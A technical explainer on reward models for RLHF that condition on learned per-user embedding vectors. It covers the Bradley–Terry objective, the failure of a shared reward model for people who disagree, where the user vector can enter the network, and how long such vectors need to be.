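# Reward models conditioned on learned user embedding vectors

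## One shared reward model, and why it misfits people who disagree

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer, usually written by a language model, and outputs a single number as the answer's score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it gives a higher score to the answer people would pick. Most reward models give an answer the same score no matter who will read it. A user-conditioned reward model also takes a user vector, a list of numbers that training fits to one person's choices. Everyone shares the network but has their own vector, so the same answer can score high for one reader and low for another.

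Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common way of fitting a language model to what people like. Developers start with a language model already trained on example answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called the annotator, marks the better one. The developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model to predict which answer an annotator will mark. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) tunes the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. It is based on the same assumption about how people choose, so it has the same problem when people disagree.

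The reward model is normally a language model with a different output. In the usual design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small linear layer called the reward head turns the network's final hidden state into one score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) starts from the same design and adds that training keeps only the output at the answer's last token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

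### The Bradley–Terry model

Something has to tie scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write x for the prompt, y1 and y2 for the two answers, r for the score, and ≻ for "is preferable to". The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

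The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the lead matters, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction.

Training turns this into a loss. For a label on which the annotator chose y1 over y2, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)).

If the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over all labels, which means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

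Neither formula includes the person who made the choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this the assumption of preference uniformity, meaning that P(y1 ≻ y2 | x, u) = P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) for every user u. They grant that the assumption may be reasonable for things most people want, such as factual accuracy and safety. It is much harder to defend for the style of a text.

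### Seven people against three

Suppose n people compare the same two answers to the same prompt, and k of them choose y1. Let s be the lead of y1 over y2. The total loss is

−k log σ(s) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(s)),

and its derivative with respect to s is nσ(s) − k. That is zero exactly when σ(s) = k/n. The best-fitting shared model reproduces the vote share.

Suppose ten people compare two summaries of a post, one long and one short. Seven always prefer the longer summary and three always prefer the shorter. A shared reward model fits a 0.7 probability that a reader prefers the longer one, which corresponds to a reward lead of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The true probability is 1 for each of the seven and 0 for each of the three, so the model is off by 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. Collecting more labels doesn't help, since 7,000 votes out of 10,000 lead to the same fit. The average loss settles at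 0.61 per label, not far below the 0.69 from always predicting 0.5, even though every label is predictable once you know which reader gave it.

Tuning can then turn a modest lead into a near-certain choice. In the standard theory, the best language model for a given reward multiplies its original odds of writing y1 rather than y2 by e^(s/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. For the summaries, that factor is (7/3)^(1/β), which is 5.4 at β = 0.5, the value Li and colleagues use for their summarisation experiments with DPO, and almost 4,800 at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, a 70% vote for long summaries therefore leads the model to write them almost every time, for all ten readers.

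Li and colleagues prove two lemmas that generalise the example. By the first, for any pair in the training data, the probability under the fitted shared model equals the fraction of labels on that pair that favour y1. They describe this as equivalent to majority voting, which is a little loose, because the fit preserves the share of the vote and the winner takes over only when someone optimises against the scores. The second lemma concerns a majority group and a minority group. The shared probability is the average of the two groups' own probabilities, weighted by size, so its distance from the minority's probability is the majority's share of the population times the gap between the groups. Its distance from the majority's probability is the minority's share times the same gap. The minority therefore gets the worse fit, and the fit gets worse still as the majority grows: at nine against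 one, the lone dissenter is off by 0.9. (With two groups of exactly equal size the errors are equal, a case that the lemma's wording passes over.)

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, consider the same problem from the position of whoever must pick an answer. If 51% of an audience prefer one answer and 49% the other, always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while sampling in proportion to the vote leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They compare this with a game in which the player sees the user before choosing. Seeing the user never lowers the expected success rate, and it helps more when people's preferences differ more. For the ten summary readers, the rate rises from 0.7 to 1.

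### Where the vote-share result stops

The lemma on vote shares treats each pair of answers separately, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, which has to fit every comparison that answer appears in. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze this case in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treating the annotator's identity as "hidden context", or information that affects the labels but isn't given to the model. They prove that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to a rival, averaged over all its rivals.

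Borda count can rank one answer above another that most people prefer. Say six people rank three answers A, B, C in that order, and four rank them B, C, A. Six of the ten prefer A to B, but all ten prefer B to C, while only six prefer A to C. B therefore has the higher Borda count (0.7 against 0.6), and the fitted Bradley–Terry model gives A only about a 0.42 chance against B. So a shared model doesn't reliably match the majority's preference on a given pair. The more basic complaint, that a single set of scores has to represent people whose rankings conflict, still holds. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators then have an incentive to misreport their preferences, since each label affects the scores used for everyone.

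The lemma also covers only pairs that were in the training data, and performance on new pairs looks worse. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five each). Excluding pairs on which everyone was lukewarm, annotators disagreed about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, verbosity was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%, so the example of people disagreeing over long and short summaries is realistic. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on each dataset and tested on 500 held-out pairs were about as decisive on contested pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed, even when training used every annotator's label. A network that reproduced vote shares everywhere would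 have predicted probabilities near 0.5 on the contested pairs. Presumably the models have to guess at new pairs from other prompts, and it is harder to guess how divided people will be than which answer tends to win.

Many developers discard the vote share before training starts. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that the literature on preference tuning generally assumes that everyone's preferences are alike, and so merges the labels by majority vote or a similar rule. A majority vote reduces the ten summary readers' choices to a single label for the longer summary. The loss then keeps falling as the longer summary's lead grows, so the fitted probability and the error for the three dissenters both approach 1.

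Some disagreement is noise that no information about the annotator would remove. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. But Zhang and colleagues trace more than 75% of the disagreements they examined to things like verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts, on which a person might hold a steady view.

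### Putting the person into the score

To model steady views, the data must record who held them. The usual preference dataset is a list of triples (x, y1, y2), with y1 the answer the annotator chose. Li and colleagues define a personalized dataset as a list of quadruples (x, y1, y2, u), where u identifies the person who chose y1 over y2. In general u can include text about the person, but in the simplest case it is only a number. Barreto and colleagues point out how little this asks: the id need not reveal who anyone is, and whoever collected the labels already had the information. The score becomes r(x, y, u), and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

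P(y1 ≻ y2 | x, u) = σ(r(x, y1, u) − r(x, y2, u)).

The loss is the same as before, except that each score also takes u as an input. How r should depend on u remains open, and Dong and colleagues compare several possible designs.

A single model for all users ignores u. It can learn from every label, and it has the faults already described.

At the other extreme, developers train a separate reward model for each user on that user's labels alone. Other people's preferences can't affect it, and with enough labels it should in principle be the best possible model of that person. Dong and colleagues found this approach a strong baseline on datasets with thousands of labels per user, but few real users provide that many. People in PRISM, a public collection of preferences over chatbot answers, average only 5.7 conversations each, according to Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty-Aware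 Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. A network with billions of weights can't learn what a good answer looks like from so little data, and each user's network would have to learn this from scratch. A service with 1,500 users would also have to store 1,500 networks.

The design between these extremes has one shared network plus a vector e_u for each user. Barreto and colleagues describe the general scheme as a large set of parameters that all users share and a small set that belongs to one user. The large set is trained on every user's labels and captures what people have in common, including the ability to read the text. The small set only has to capture how this user differs, which is far easier to learn from a few dozen choices. The vector can enter the network in more than one place, and it can be short. In *Reward Basis Decomposition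 for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), for example, all users share a small set of reward directions and differ only in the weight each one gets.

### A table with one row per user

Li and colleagues build the simplest version of this design, using a lookup table with one row per user id. To score an answer for user 4, the program passes row 4 to the network along with the text. The rows hold no information about the users when training starts. Li and colleagues fill them with the vectors of random words from the language model's vocabulary, which they found to speed up training compared with random numbers, and then train the table and the network together. Ten people supplied the data by comparing summaries of Reddit posts, so the table had ten rows for known users and a row 0, the generic user, for everybody else.

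In a toy version, each row of the table holds a single number e_u, and the score is r(x, y, u) = e_u × (length of y), in units that make the long summary exactly one unit longer than the short one. User u then prefers the long summary with probability σ(e_u). Training raises the numbers of the seven readers who prefer the long summary and lowers those of the three who prefer the short one. Once the numbers reach 3 and −3, the model gives each reader's actual choice a probability of 0.95, and the average loss is 0.05, whereas the shared model could not get below 0.61. In a real network, nobody specifies that length matters. Whatever divides the annotators, whether length, formality or something else, has to be learned from the labels, and a given row may not end up holding anything so easy to interpret.

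Consider one label in which user 4 chose y1 over y2. Both scores use row 4 and the shared network, including the reward head, so both receive a gradient, the signal that tells training which way to move each number. Let p be the probability that the model had given to user 4's choice. The gradient for the row is

∂L/∂e_4 = −(1 − p) × (∂r(x, y1, 4)/∂e_4 − ∂r(x, y2, 4)/∂e_4).

Training moves against the gradient, so row 4 shifts in the direction that most raises the lead of the chosen answer. The shift is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability, and a label the model predicted with near certainty hardly moves the row. The gradient for every other user's row is exactly zero, though those rows may still change slightly because AdamW, the optimiser that Li and colleagues use, carries over momentum from earlier steps and steadily shrinks weights. The label affects other users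 only through the shared network, unless the table stores each row as a generic vector plus a personal offset, in which case the label also moves the generic vector.

The shared network gets much more evidence than any one annotator's row, and some rows get much more than others. Li and colleagues trained on 23,292 comparisons from the ten busiest annotators in their dataset. Every comparison updated the shared network, but only 5,244 updated the most prolific annotator's row and 1,209 updated the least prolific's.

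The table has two precursors. The first is work on classifying text for qualities that readers judge differently, such as toxicity or humour. Kocon, Gruza and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Personal Human Biases and Representations for Subjective Tasks*, trained classifiers with learned representations of individual readers, using Wikipedia comments and texts that readers had rated for emotion. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, used a learnable matrix with one row per annotator, which added less than 1% to the model's size. They found that writing the annotator's id into the text instead made predictions worse. Xu and Jurgens contrast such embeddings with an older approach that gives each annotator a separate output layer, which copes less well with thousands of annotators who each supply few labels. The second precursor is soft-prompt tuning. Lester, Al-Rfou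 and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed a few learned vectors before the input text's vectors and trained only those, one set per task, keeping the language model frozen. With five vectors per task, they trained 20,480 numbers instead of 11 billion. Li and colleagues learn vectors for each person instead of each task, and they also train the network.

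## Where the user vector enters the reward network

A reward model can take in a user's vector e_u at several points between the input text and the final score. It can place the vector in front of the text as a soft prompt, use it as the reward head, or join it to the network's internal summary of the answer and run both through a small extra network. It can also omit the vector and read the user's id as ordinary text in the prompt. The choice affects which differences between people the model can learn and how much computation it takes to score one answer for a thousand users.

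### Soft prompts

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Li, Lipton and Leqi tested a design that places e_u before the first token's vector. The network processes e_u like any other token's vector, although it corresponds to no word. The reward head, which is the final layer, is unchanged and shared by all users. The tests used GPT-J, an open language model with six billion weights, and one token per annotator. The vectors must all be the same length, so e_u has 4,096 numbers, like every other token vector in GPT-J. A second token for the same user would bring the total to 8,192.

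The user's influence spreads through attention. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, in amounts that depend on dot products between vectors computed from each pair of tokens. The user token can therefore have a strong effect on one word's vector and almost none on another's. Each later layer starts from vectors that the user token has already altered, and the reward head computes the score from the last token's final vector. A soft prompt can in principle represent a user who likes short answers to factual questions and long ones about cooking, because every layer has access to the topic, the length and the user's vector together.

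In GPT-J, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The user token comes first, so its vectors don't depend on the prompt or the answer, and a program can compute them once per user and store them. The text's vectors do depend on the user, so scoring the same answer for a second user requires running the whole text through the network again.

### The user id as ordinary text

The baseline without a dedicated user vector adds a line such as "User 4" to the prompt and trains the reward model as usual. The id passes through the same layers as a soft prompt would, so in principle the network can personalize to the same extent.

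The embedding row e_4 belongs to user 4 alone, whereas the token vector for "4" is also used in every date, price and recipe that contains a 4. Longer ids may share tokens, so the network may treat users 17 and 171 as related when they have nothing in common. When ids are written in the text, what the network learns about a person is tied to a string with no meaning of its own and stored mostly in weights that all users share, so a label from one user can disturb the predictions for others. Adding a new user also means training the network further, because there is no small set of numbers to fit for that person. Deng and colleagues found that ids in the text made predictions worse, which fits this account, though they were predicting annotators' labels on single texts, not choices between two answers.

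### Reward heads

At the other end of the network, the ordinary reward model computes its score as an inner product: it multiplies each entry of the final hidden state h(x, y) by the matching weight in the reward head and adds up the results. Li and colleagues point out that the user vector can take the place of those weights. The score becomes

r(x, y, u) = e_u · h(x, y),

and the probability that user u prefers y1 is σ(e_u · (h(x, y1) − h(x, y2))). They describe this option without testing it.

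In a simplified example, the hidden state has only two entries, the answer's length and its accuracy. Answer y1 has the values (2, 1) and y2 has (1, 0.5). User A values both qualities and has the vector (2, 1). A's scores are 5 for y1 and 2.5 for y2, a lead of 2.5, so the model gives a probability of 0.92 that A prefers y1. User B values accuracy as much as A does but dislikes length, and has the vector (−2, 1). B's scores are −3 and −1.5, a lead of −1.5, so the probability that B prefers y1 is 0.18.

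If both users instead share the vector (0, 1), the average of their two vectors, A's taste for length and B's distaste for it cancel. Only accuracy counts, so the lead is 0.5 for each user. The model then predicts 0.62 for both, which is far too low for A and gets B's preference backwards. A shared model trained on this pair alone would do no better, because it would predict the average of the two users' probabilities, 0.55.

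Real hidden states have thousands of entries, with no labels such as "length" or "accuracy". This design also makes e_u as long as the hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in GPT-J. Several groups therefore shrink the hidden state first. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes features from a late layer of an existing language model, passes them through a learned function that all users share and that outputs far fewer numbers, and multiplies the result by a short user vector. The paper is mainly theoretical and assumes that users vary enough for their vectors to cover every dimension together. If no user in the data cares about some quality, the labels provide no information about how to represent it.

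Barreto and colleagues do the shrinking inside the network. They replace the final layer of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, with d outputs that they call reward features, and train those together with a vector of d weights for each rater. In most of their comparisons d is 32. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) has the same structure under the name of base reward functions, each of which scores the answer in its own way, with a user vector to weight them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* starts from an existing reward model and writes Δ for the difference between its embeddings of the two answers. The probability that user u makes the recorded choice is

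σ(Δᵀ V w_u),

where V is a matrix whose K columns are shared reward directions and w_u holds the user's K weights. One can read the product as K features of the answer pair, weighted by the user, or as a full-length reward head V w_u assembled from K shared parts. Both readings give the same number.

Because all these scores are linear in the user's weights, a reward head can fit a user who wants short factual answers and long recipes only if the shared network computes the length of factual answers and the length of cooking answers as separate features. Adding features relaxes this limit. With as many features as training users, the limit can disappear for those users, because each feature can be one user's reward function. Barreto and colleagues warn against using that many features, since the model then amounts to a set of separate reward models, and its features need not describe anyone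 else.

How the network learned its features also matters. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who each like or dislike 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. For one comparison model, they took a reward model trained without information about who chose what and retuned its final layer for each new user on ten of that user's choices. It predicted 500 new users' preferences no better than the shared model did, while the reward-feature model with 32 features, also adapted on ten choices, was right around 70% of the time. They conclude that features learned without regard to the rater don't capture how people vary. That is plausible, since a network trained on the combined choices of people who like adverbs and people who hate them gains little from representing adverbs. But the final layer of Gemma 2B has 2,048 weights, and ten labels are very few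 for fitting them, so the gap may be partly due to the length of the vector. The way features are learned also affects the reward-basis approach, which builds on the embedding from an existing reward model and can only use what that embedding preserves.

### Concatenation, and the term that cancels

Concatenation means writing e_u and the hidden state end to end as one longer vector. The simplest next step is a single linear layer that turns the joined vector into a score:

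r(x, y, u) = w · h(x, y) + v · e_u + b.

This looks personalized, since users with different vectors get different scores. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the lead of one answer over the other, and the user is the same for both answers. When the program subtracts, v · e_u and b drop out:

r(x, y1, u) − r(x, y2, u) = w · (h(x, y1) − h(x, y2)).

With w = (0, 1), if the user term adds 3 to user A's scores and subtracts 3 from user B's, the two answers from the example score 4 and 3.5 for A, and −2 and −2.5 for B. The first answer leads by 0.5 for both users, so the model predicts the same probability, 0.62, that each prefers it. The user vector shifts all of a person's scores equally and has no effect on which answer the model ranks higher.

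Training can't fix this because ∂r/∂e_u equals v for both answers, which makes the gradient for a user's row zero whatever the labels are.

A score of the form f(x, y) + g(x, u) ranks the answers to a given prompt x the same way for every user u, however complicated g is. A personalized model therefore has to combine the user vector with the answer in some way other than addition. A reward head multiplies them, and a soft prompt combines them through attention and the layers that follow it. A model that concatenates them needs a nonlinear step afterward.

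Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, supply that step with a multilayer perceptron, a small network of simple units. (They don't look e_u up in a table; an encoder infers it from a few of the person's labelled pairs.) Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a bend, for instance the function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units are enough to show how the bend helps. Let length run from 0 to 1, let the user vector be a single number e, and let

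score = ReLU(length + e − 1) − ReLU(length − e).

The score equals the length for a reader with e = 1 and minus the length for a reader with e = 0. The user's number is only added inside each unit, but it determines whether the active unit is the one that rewards length or the one that penalizes it. Since the perceptron accepts a vector of any size, e_u can have any number of dimensions. The perceptron can also learn the rule about facts and recipes if the final hidden state still contains both the topic and the length, but it can't change how the language model processed the text.

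One apparently different design turns out to be a reward head once the cancelling term is gone. In an ideal-point model, the user vector marks a spot in the same space as the answers, and people prefer whichever answer lies nearer to their spot. If the score is minus the squared distance, it expands to

−|h − e_u|² = 2 e_u · h − |h|² − |e_u|².

The last term depends only on the user and cancels. This leaves an inner product between the user and answer vectors, plus a term −|h|² that is the same for every user. This explains why Barreto and colleagues describe ideal-point models as similar to theirs but slightly more complex.

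The constraint is looser when the user-conditioned network is a language model instead of a reward model. Li and colleagues mention a variant of DPO in which a linear layer merges e_u with the last hidden state just before the model computes next-token probabilities. The user's contribution is again a fixed shift added to the hidden state, but it doesn't cancel, because the output layer gives each token its own score. The shift can make "furthermore" more likely for one user and "so" more likely for another. It can also change the probability of the token that ends the answer, and so affect the answer's length. Li and colleagues tested only the soft prompt here too.

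Cancellation also makes it possible to use such a language model as a reward model. In the standard theory, the reward behind a tuned model π is β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) plus β log Z(x), where π_SFT is the starting model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which cannot be computed in practice. In a user-conditioned version, Z depends on the prompt and the user but not on the answer, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared for the same user. Li, Lipton and Leqi can therefore rank the two answers with the first term alone.

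The labels don't fix the overall level of a user's scores, so an answer that scores 3 for one person and 1 for another hasn't necessarily pleased the first person more. In the simulated control tasks of Poddar and colleagues, the learned rewards also had vastly different scales for different users, which is a problem when a single policy has to learn from all of them. Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to the others in the data. This average lies between 0 and 1, and using it raised the trained agent's success rate in their maze-navigation test.

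### Scoring one answer for many people

The place where the vector enters also determines how much work a program can reuse.

| Entry point | Where user and answer interact | Length of the user vector | Passes through the language model to score one answer for 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | In every layer | One token vector, or a multiple of it | 1,000 |
| Id as text | In every layer | No vector | 1,000 |
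| Reward head | In one multiplication at the end | The hidden state's length, or any shorter length after a shared projection | 1 |
| Concatenation and a small nonlinear network | In the small network | Any | 1, plus 1,000 runs of the small network |

Storage is hardly an issue for any of these designs. Vectors of 4,096 numbers for 1,500 users come to about six million numbers, a thousandth of the size of GPT-J. However, some designs need far more passes through the network than others. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues generated 40 answers to each of the 985 prompts in their test set and selected the best ones for each of 500 simulated users who were not part of training. With a reward head, the network has to process each of the 39,400 answers only once, and scoring an answer for each user then takes 32 multiplications. With a soft prompt, the network would have to process every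 answer once per user, which comes to 19.7 million passes.

*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues for training reward models on stored embeddings, whether or not the models are conditioned on users, because such models have far fewer parameters and take much less compute to train and evaluate. It also notes that a language model already produces embeddings while generating text, so the reward model's input requires no extra computation. For a personalized reward head, this holds only if the features come from the model that wrote the answer. A separately trained reward network still has to process each answer once.

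Reusing a forward pass across users saves a lot of computation when many people choose from the same stock of answers, or when researchers test one model on hundreds of users. It saves nothing during training, because each comparison comes from one person, so a soft prompt needs the same two passes per comparison as a shared model. The same is true of a chatbot that writes a new answer for each user, because it scores each answer for only one person.

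A reward head also lets a developer adapt a language model to a new user without further reinforcement learning, which Barreto and colleagues consider perhaps the main reason to use one. Existing methods can train a policy that adapts to any weighted sum of known features, with the weights supplied only at the time of use. The developer fits the new user's vector and supplies it as the weights. The developer can also add features by hand, such as a safety score, next to the learned ones. A soft prompt allows neither, because the effect of each of its numbers on the score can't be isolated.

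### Vectors built from a graph

In all of these designs except Poddar and colleagues' encoder, the vector is a free row of numbers that training fits to one person's labels. Some newer designs compute it from data on who chose what. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) borrows this idea from recommender systems, which use the purchases of people with similar histories to predict what someone will buy.

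The user vectors come from a graph with one node for each user and one for each answer. An edge joins each user to every answer they compared, and it is positive if they chose the answer and negative if they rejected it. Each node starts with a random vector of 512 numbers. In each round, a user's new vector combines the old one with the vectors of the answers the user chose and, through different weights, the vectors of those the user rejected. The answers update from their users in the same way. After two rounds, a user's vector includes information from other users who compared the same answers, and after four rounds it also includes information from users who share no answers with that user. The score within the graph is the inner product of a user's vector and an answer's vector, and training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss on this score.

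The graph can't score an answer that isn't in it, because it never processes any text. Choi and colleagues therefore carry the user vectors over to a language model. They freeze the model's weights and add low-rank corrections, each a product of two narrow matrices. One correction is shared by all users, and eight more are "experts". A small gating network uses the user's vector to compute which expert to switch on and how strongly, so the same text can pass through somewhat different weights for different users. The user's effect doesn't cancel when two answers are compared, because the choice of expert multiplies the vectors of the text. As with a soft prompt, the network has to run again for each user. Users with the same simulated tastes tended to get the same experts, though some experts went unused.

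Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, apply a graph of users and items to language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as planning a trip. They repeatedly average each node's vector with those of its neighbours. Two small networks then split the user's vector into an "interest" part and a "conformity" part, the second meant to absorb choices that merely follow what is popular. Training gives extra weight to unpopular items in the interest part and to popular ones in the conformity part, though they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a true separation. They then recombine the parts and take the inner product with an encoding of the agent's proposed action, so the user's vector enters just as it does in a reward head. They also keep a running mean and variance of each user's scores and judge new scores against them, which is another way to handle the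 fact that labels do not determine each user's level.

### Tests on the same data

No published study seems to have compared all four entry points using the same data and the same method of learning user vectors. Choi and colleagues come closest, with 10,000 simulated users on UltraFeedback, a collection of language-model answers with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each user belongs to a group that judges answers by only one of these qualities. One version has two groups and eight labels per user, and the other has four groups and sixteen labels. The figures below are percentage accuracies on new pairs of answers for users in the training data, with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model as the base.

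| User vector and entry point | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| No user vector | 61.8 | 56.2 |
| Learned row, as an extra token | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| Learned row, selecting experts | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| Graph vector, as an extra token | 62.7 | 62.3 |
| Graph vector, selecting experts | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Inferred vector, concatenation and a small network | 61.1 | 56.0 |

With four groups, moving the graph vector from an extra token to the experts adds 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between training runs, while replacing it with a learned row lowers the score by 5.8 points. With two groups, changing the entry point makes a difference of 1.1 points and changing the vector's source makes a difference of 1.7, but the runs with the extra token varied by almost a point. For these simulated users, the source of the vector mattered more than its entry point. A learned row is learned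 from only eight or sixteen labels, while a graph vector also draws on the labels of people with similar choices.

The concatenation result is harder to interpret. Its vector comes from an encoder, so any difference from the extra token could be due to the encoder or to the entry point. The ranking also changes with the number of labels per user. With a seven-billion-weight Gemma and four groups, concatenation scored 58.9 against 57.9 for the extra token when every user had sixteen labels, but 57.6 against 58.5 when the number varied around an average of sixteen. On the pairs in the two-group data where the groups disagree, Choi and colleagues found that concatenation with the smaller model got 50.3% right, against 49.9% for the model with no user vector. Both are close to chance, so the user vector had no useful effect there, and the result can't show whether concatenation is a good place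 to put it.

Barreto and colleagues compare their reward head with the concatenation design by reproducing the protocol that Poddar and colleagues used on UltraFeedback with four kinds of simulated user. Their model reached 61.6%, and the published figure for concatenation is 61.5%. However, their reward head uses Gemma 2B and the concatenation model uses GPT-2, a much smaller and older language model, so the entry point wasn't the only difference. They also tried a version of the design from Park and colleagues in which the language model stays frozen and a perceptron with three or five layers of 32 units computes the features. It adapted poorly to a new user from ten choices, and they suspect that it had too many parameters for so few examples.

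The experiments of Choi and colleagues also left little room for any entry point to stand out. They trained a separate reward model for each true group, on all of the group's labels, to estimate the best achievable result. With the smaller Gemma, it reached 64.5% on two groups and 61.5% on four, where their own method did slightly better. The graph, which takes a plain inner product between users and answers, predicted 85% and 90% of held-out choices between answers it already contained. So the users' choices were largely predictable, but the language model couldn't infer from a new answer's text what the graph had learned about old answers from other users' votes. Choi and colleagues suspect that a small language model misses subtle differences of style between answers. They expect models with more than 30 billion parameters to do better, but lacked the hardware to try one.

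## How many numbers describe each user

The length of a user vector depends mostly on where it enters the network. In GPT-J, each user token in a soft prompt is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Li and colleagues usually use 10 user tokens (a user token length, T_u, of 10), for a total of 40,960 numbers per user. User vectors that are concatenated, or used as reward heads over a shrunken hidden state, can be far shorter.

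Lengths in published systems run from single digits to tens of thousands.

| System | How the vector enters | Numbers per user | Labels behind each vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Soft prompt | 40,960 | About 2,330 |
| Poddar and colleagues, with Llama 2 7B | Concatenation | 1,024 | 8 |
| Poddar and colleagues, with GPT-2 | Concatenation | 512 | 8 |
| Choi and colleagues | Selects experts | 512 | 8 or 16 |
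| Barreto and colleagues | Reward head | 32 | 10 for a new user |
| Lee and colleagues, on PRISM | Reward head | 8 | 5.7 conversations on average |
| *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* | Reward head | About 6, with little gain from more | 40 |

Not all of these numbers are free parameters. Poddar and colleagues compute each user's 1,024 numbers from the labelled pairs, using an encoder whose weights all users share, so the eight labels only have to indicate what kind of user it is. In their simulated control tasks, which involve no language model, they tried vector lengths of 8, 16 and 32. Lee and colleagues' eight weights have to add up to 1, so seven are free. Li and colleagues' 40,960 numbers are all free, and training has to set every one of them from the individual user's choices.

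### More numbers than labels

The ten annotators in Li and colleagues' summarisation data gave an average of about 2,330 yes-or-no labels each, so a vector with T_u = 10 has about 18 numbers per label. Many different vectors fit the same labels equally well, and most of them would predict badly on new pairs, but training doesn't choose among them at random.

A reward head with two entries shows why. The user vector starts at (0, 0), and there is a single label, for which the chosen answer's hidden state minus the rejected answer's is (1, 0.5). Every training step adds a multiple of (1, 0.5) to the vector. If training stops at (2, 1), the chosen answer's reward is 2.5 higher, and the model gives that choice a probability of 0.92. The vector (0, 5) would fit the label equally well, but gradient descent can't reach it because it isn't a multiple of (1, 0.5). The two vectors give different predictions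 for a new pair whose difference is (−0.5, 1). There, (2, 1) gives a reward difference of 0 and a probability of 0.5, which is reasonable, since the label contained no information about this pair. The vector (0, 5) gives a reward difference of 5 and a probability of 0.99, for a preference that the user has never shown.

When the features are fixed and training uses plain gradient descent, n labels can move a reward-head vector in at most n directions, however many entries it has. The vector keeps its starting value in all other directions, so a user who starts from the generic vector keeps the generic predictions there. For soft prompts the argument is only approximate, because the gradient from a given label changes as the network and the vector change, and AdamW rescales each entry separately. Still, a user's vector can have many more entries than the user has labels if it starts at a sensible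 value and doesn't move far.

The number of entries in a vector indicates little about how much it describes. A better measure is the number of directions in which users' vectors differ. Eleven vectors, one for each of ten annotators and one for a generic user, can't span more than eleven directions, whether each has 4,096 entries or 40,960. For vectors that an encoder infers, researchers count active units, the entries that vary noticeably from one user to the next.

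*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* estimates the useful number from a table of choices, with one row per user and one column per pair of answers. It applies singular value decomposition, which splits the table into independent patterns and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. On PRISM, with 40 labels per user, test performance improved little beyond six base functions, and the sizes of the patterns also level off at about six. Checking these sizes first could therefore let a developer avoid training a model at every vector length. The method needs many users to have judged the same pairs, but PRISM's participants each talked about their own topics, so the researchers used labels from language models playing the participants. Simulated participants may well differ in fewer ways than real ones, in which case six is too low.

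Restrictions on the weights also change how much a vector of a given length can express. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* compares its own method, which allows negative weights, with LoRe, an earlier method whose weights must be non-negative and add up to 1 for each user. The test uses 60 simulated users, each with positive or negative weights on a few of ten concepts. With one shared direction, LoRe predicts 50.9% of new choices, which is chance, because it can't represent a user who dislikes what another user likes. The signed method reaches 89.0% with one direction, while LoRe needs a second, opposite direction to reach 88.8%. A signed vector of length 1 thus holds the same information as a LoRe vector of length 2. Accuracy stops improving at about four directions, even though the simulated tastes involve ten concepts.

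The individual numbers in a user vector have no fixed meaning. Doubling all the shared features and halving all the user vectors leaves every score unchanged, as does mixing the features with any invertible matrix and undoing the mixing in the user vectors. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that, because of this, either the features or the user vectors tended to grow very large in training, which hurt results. It adds a penalty on the squared size of the user vectors to prevent this, and starts training from the singular value decomposition because results otherwise varied a lot between runs.

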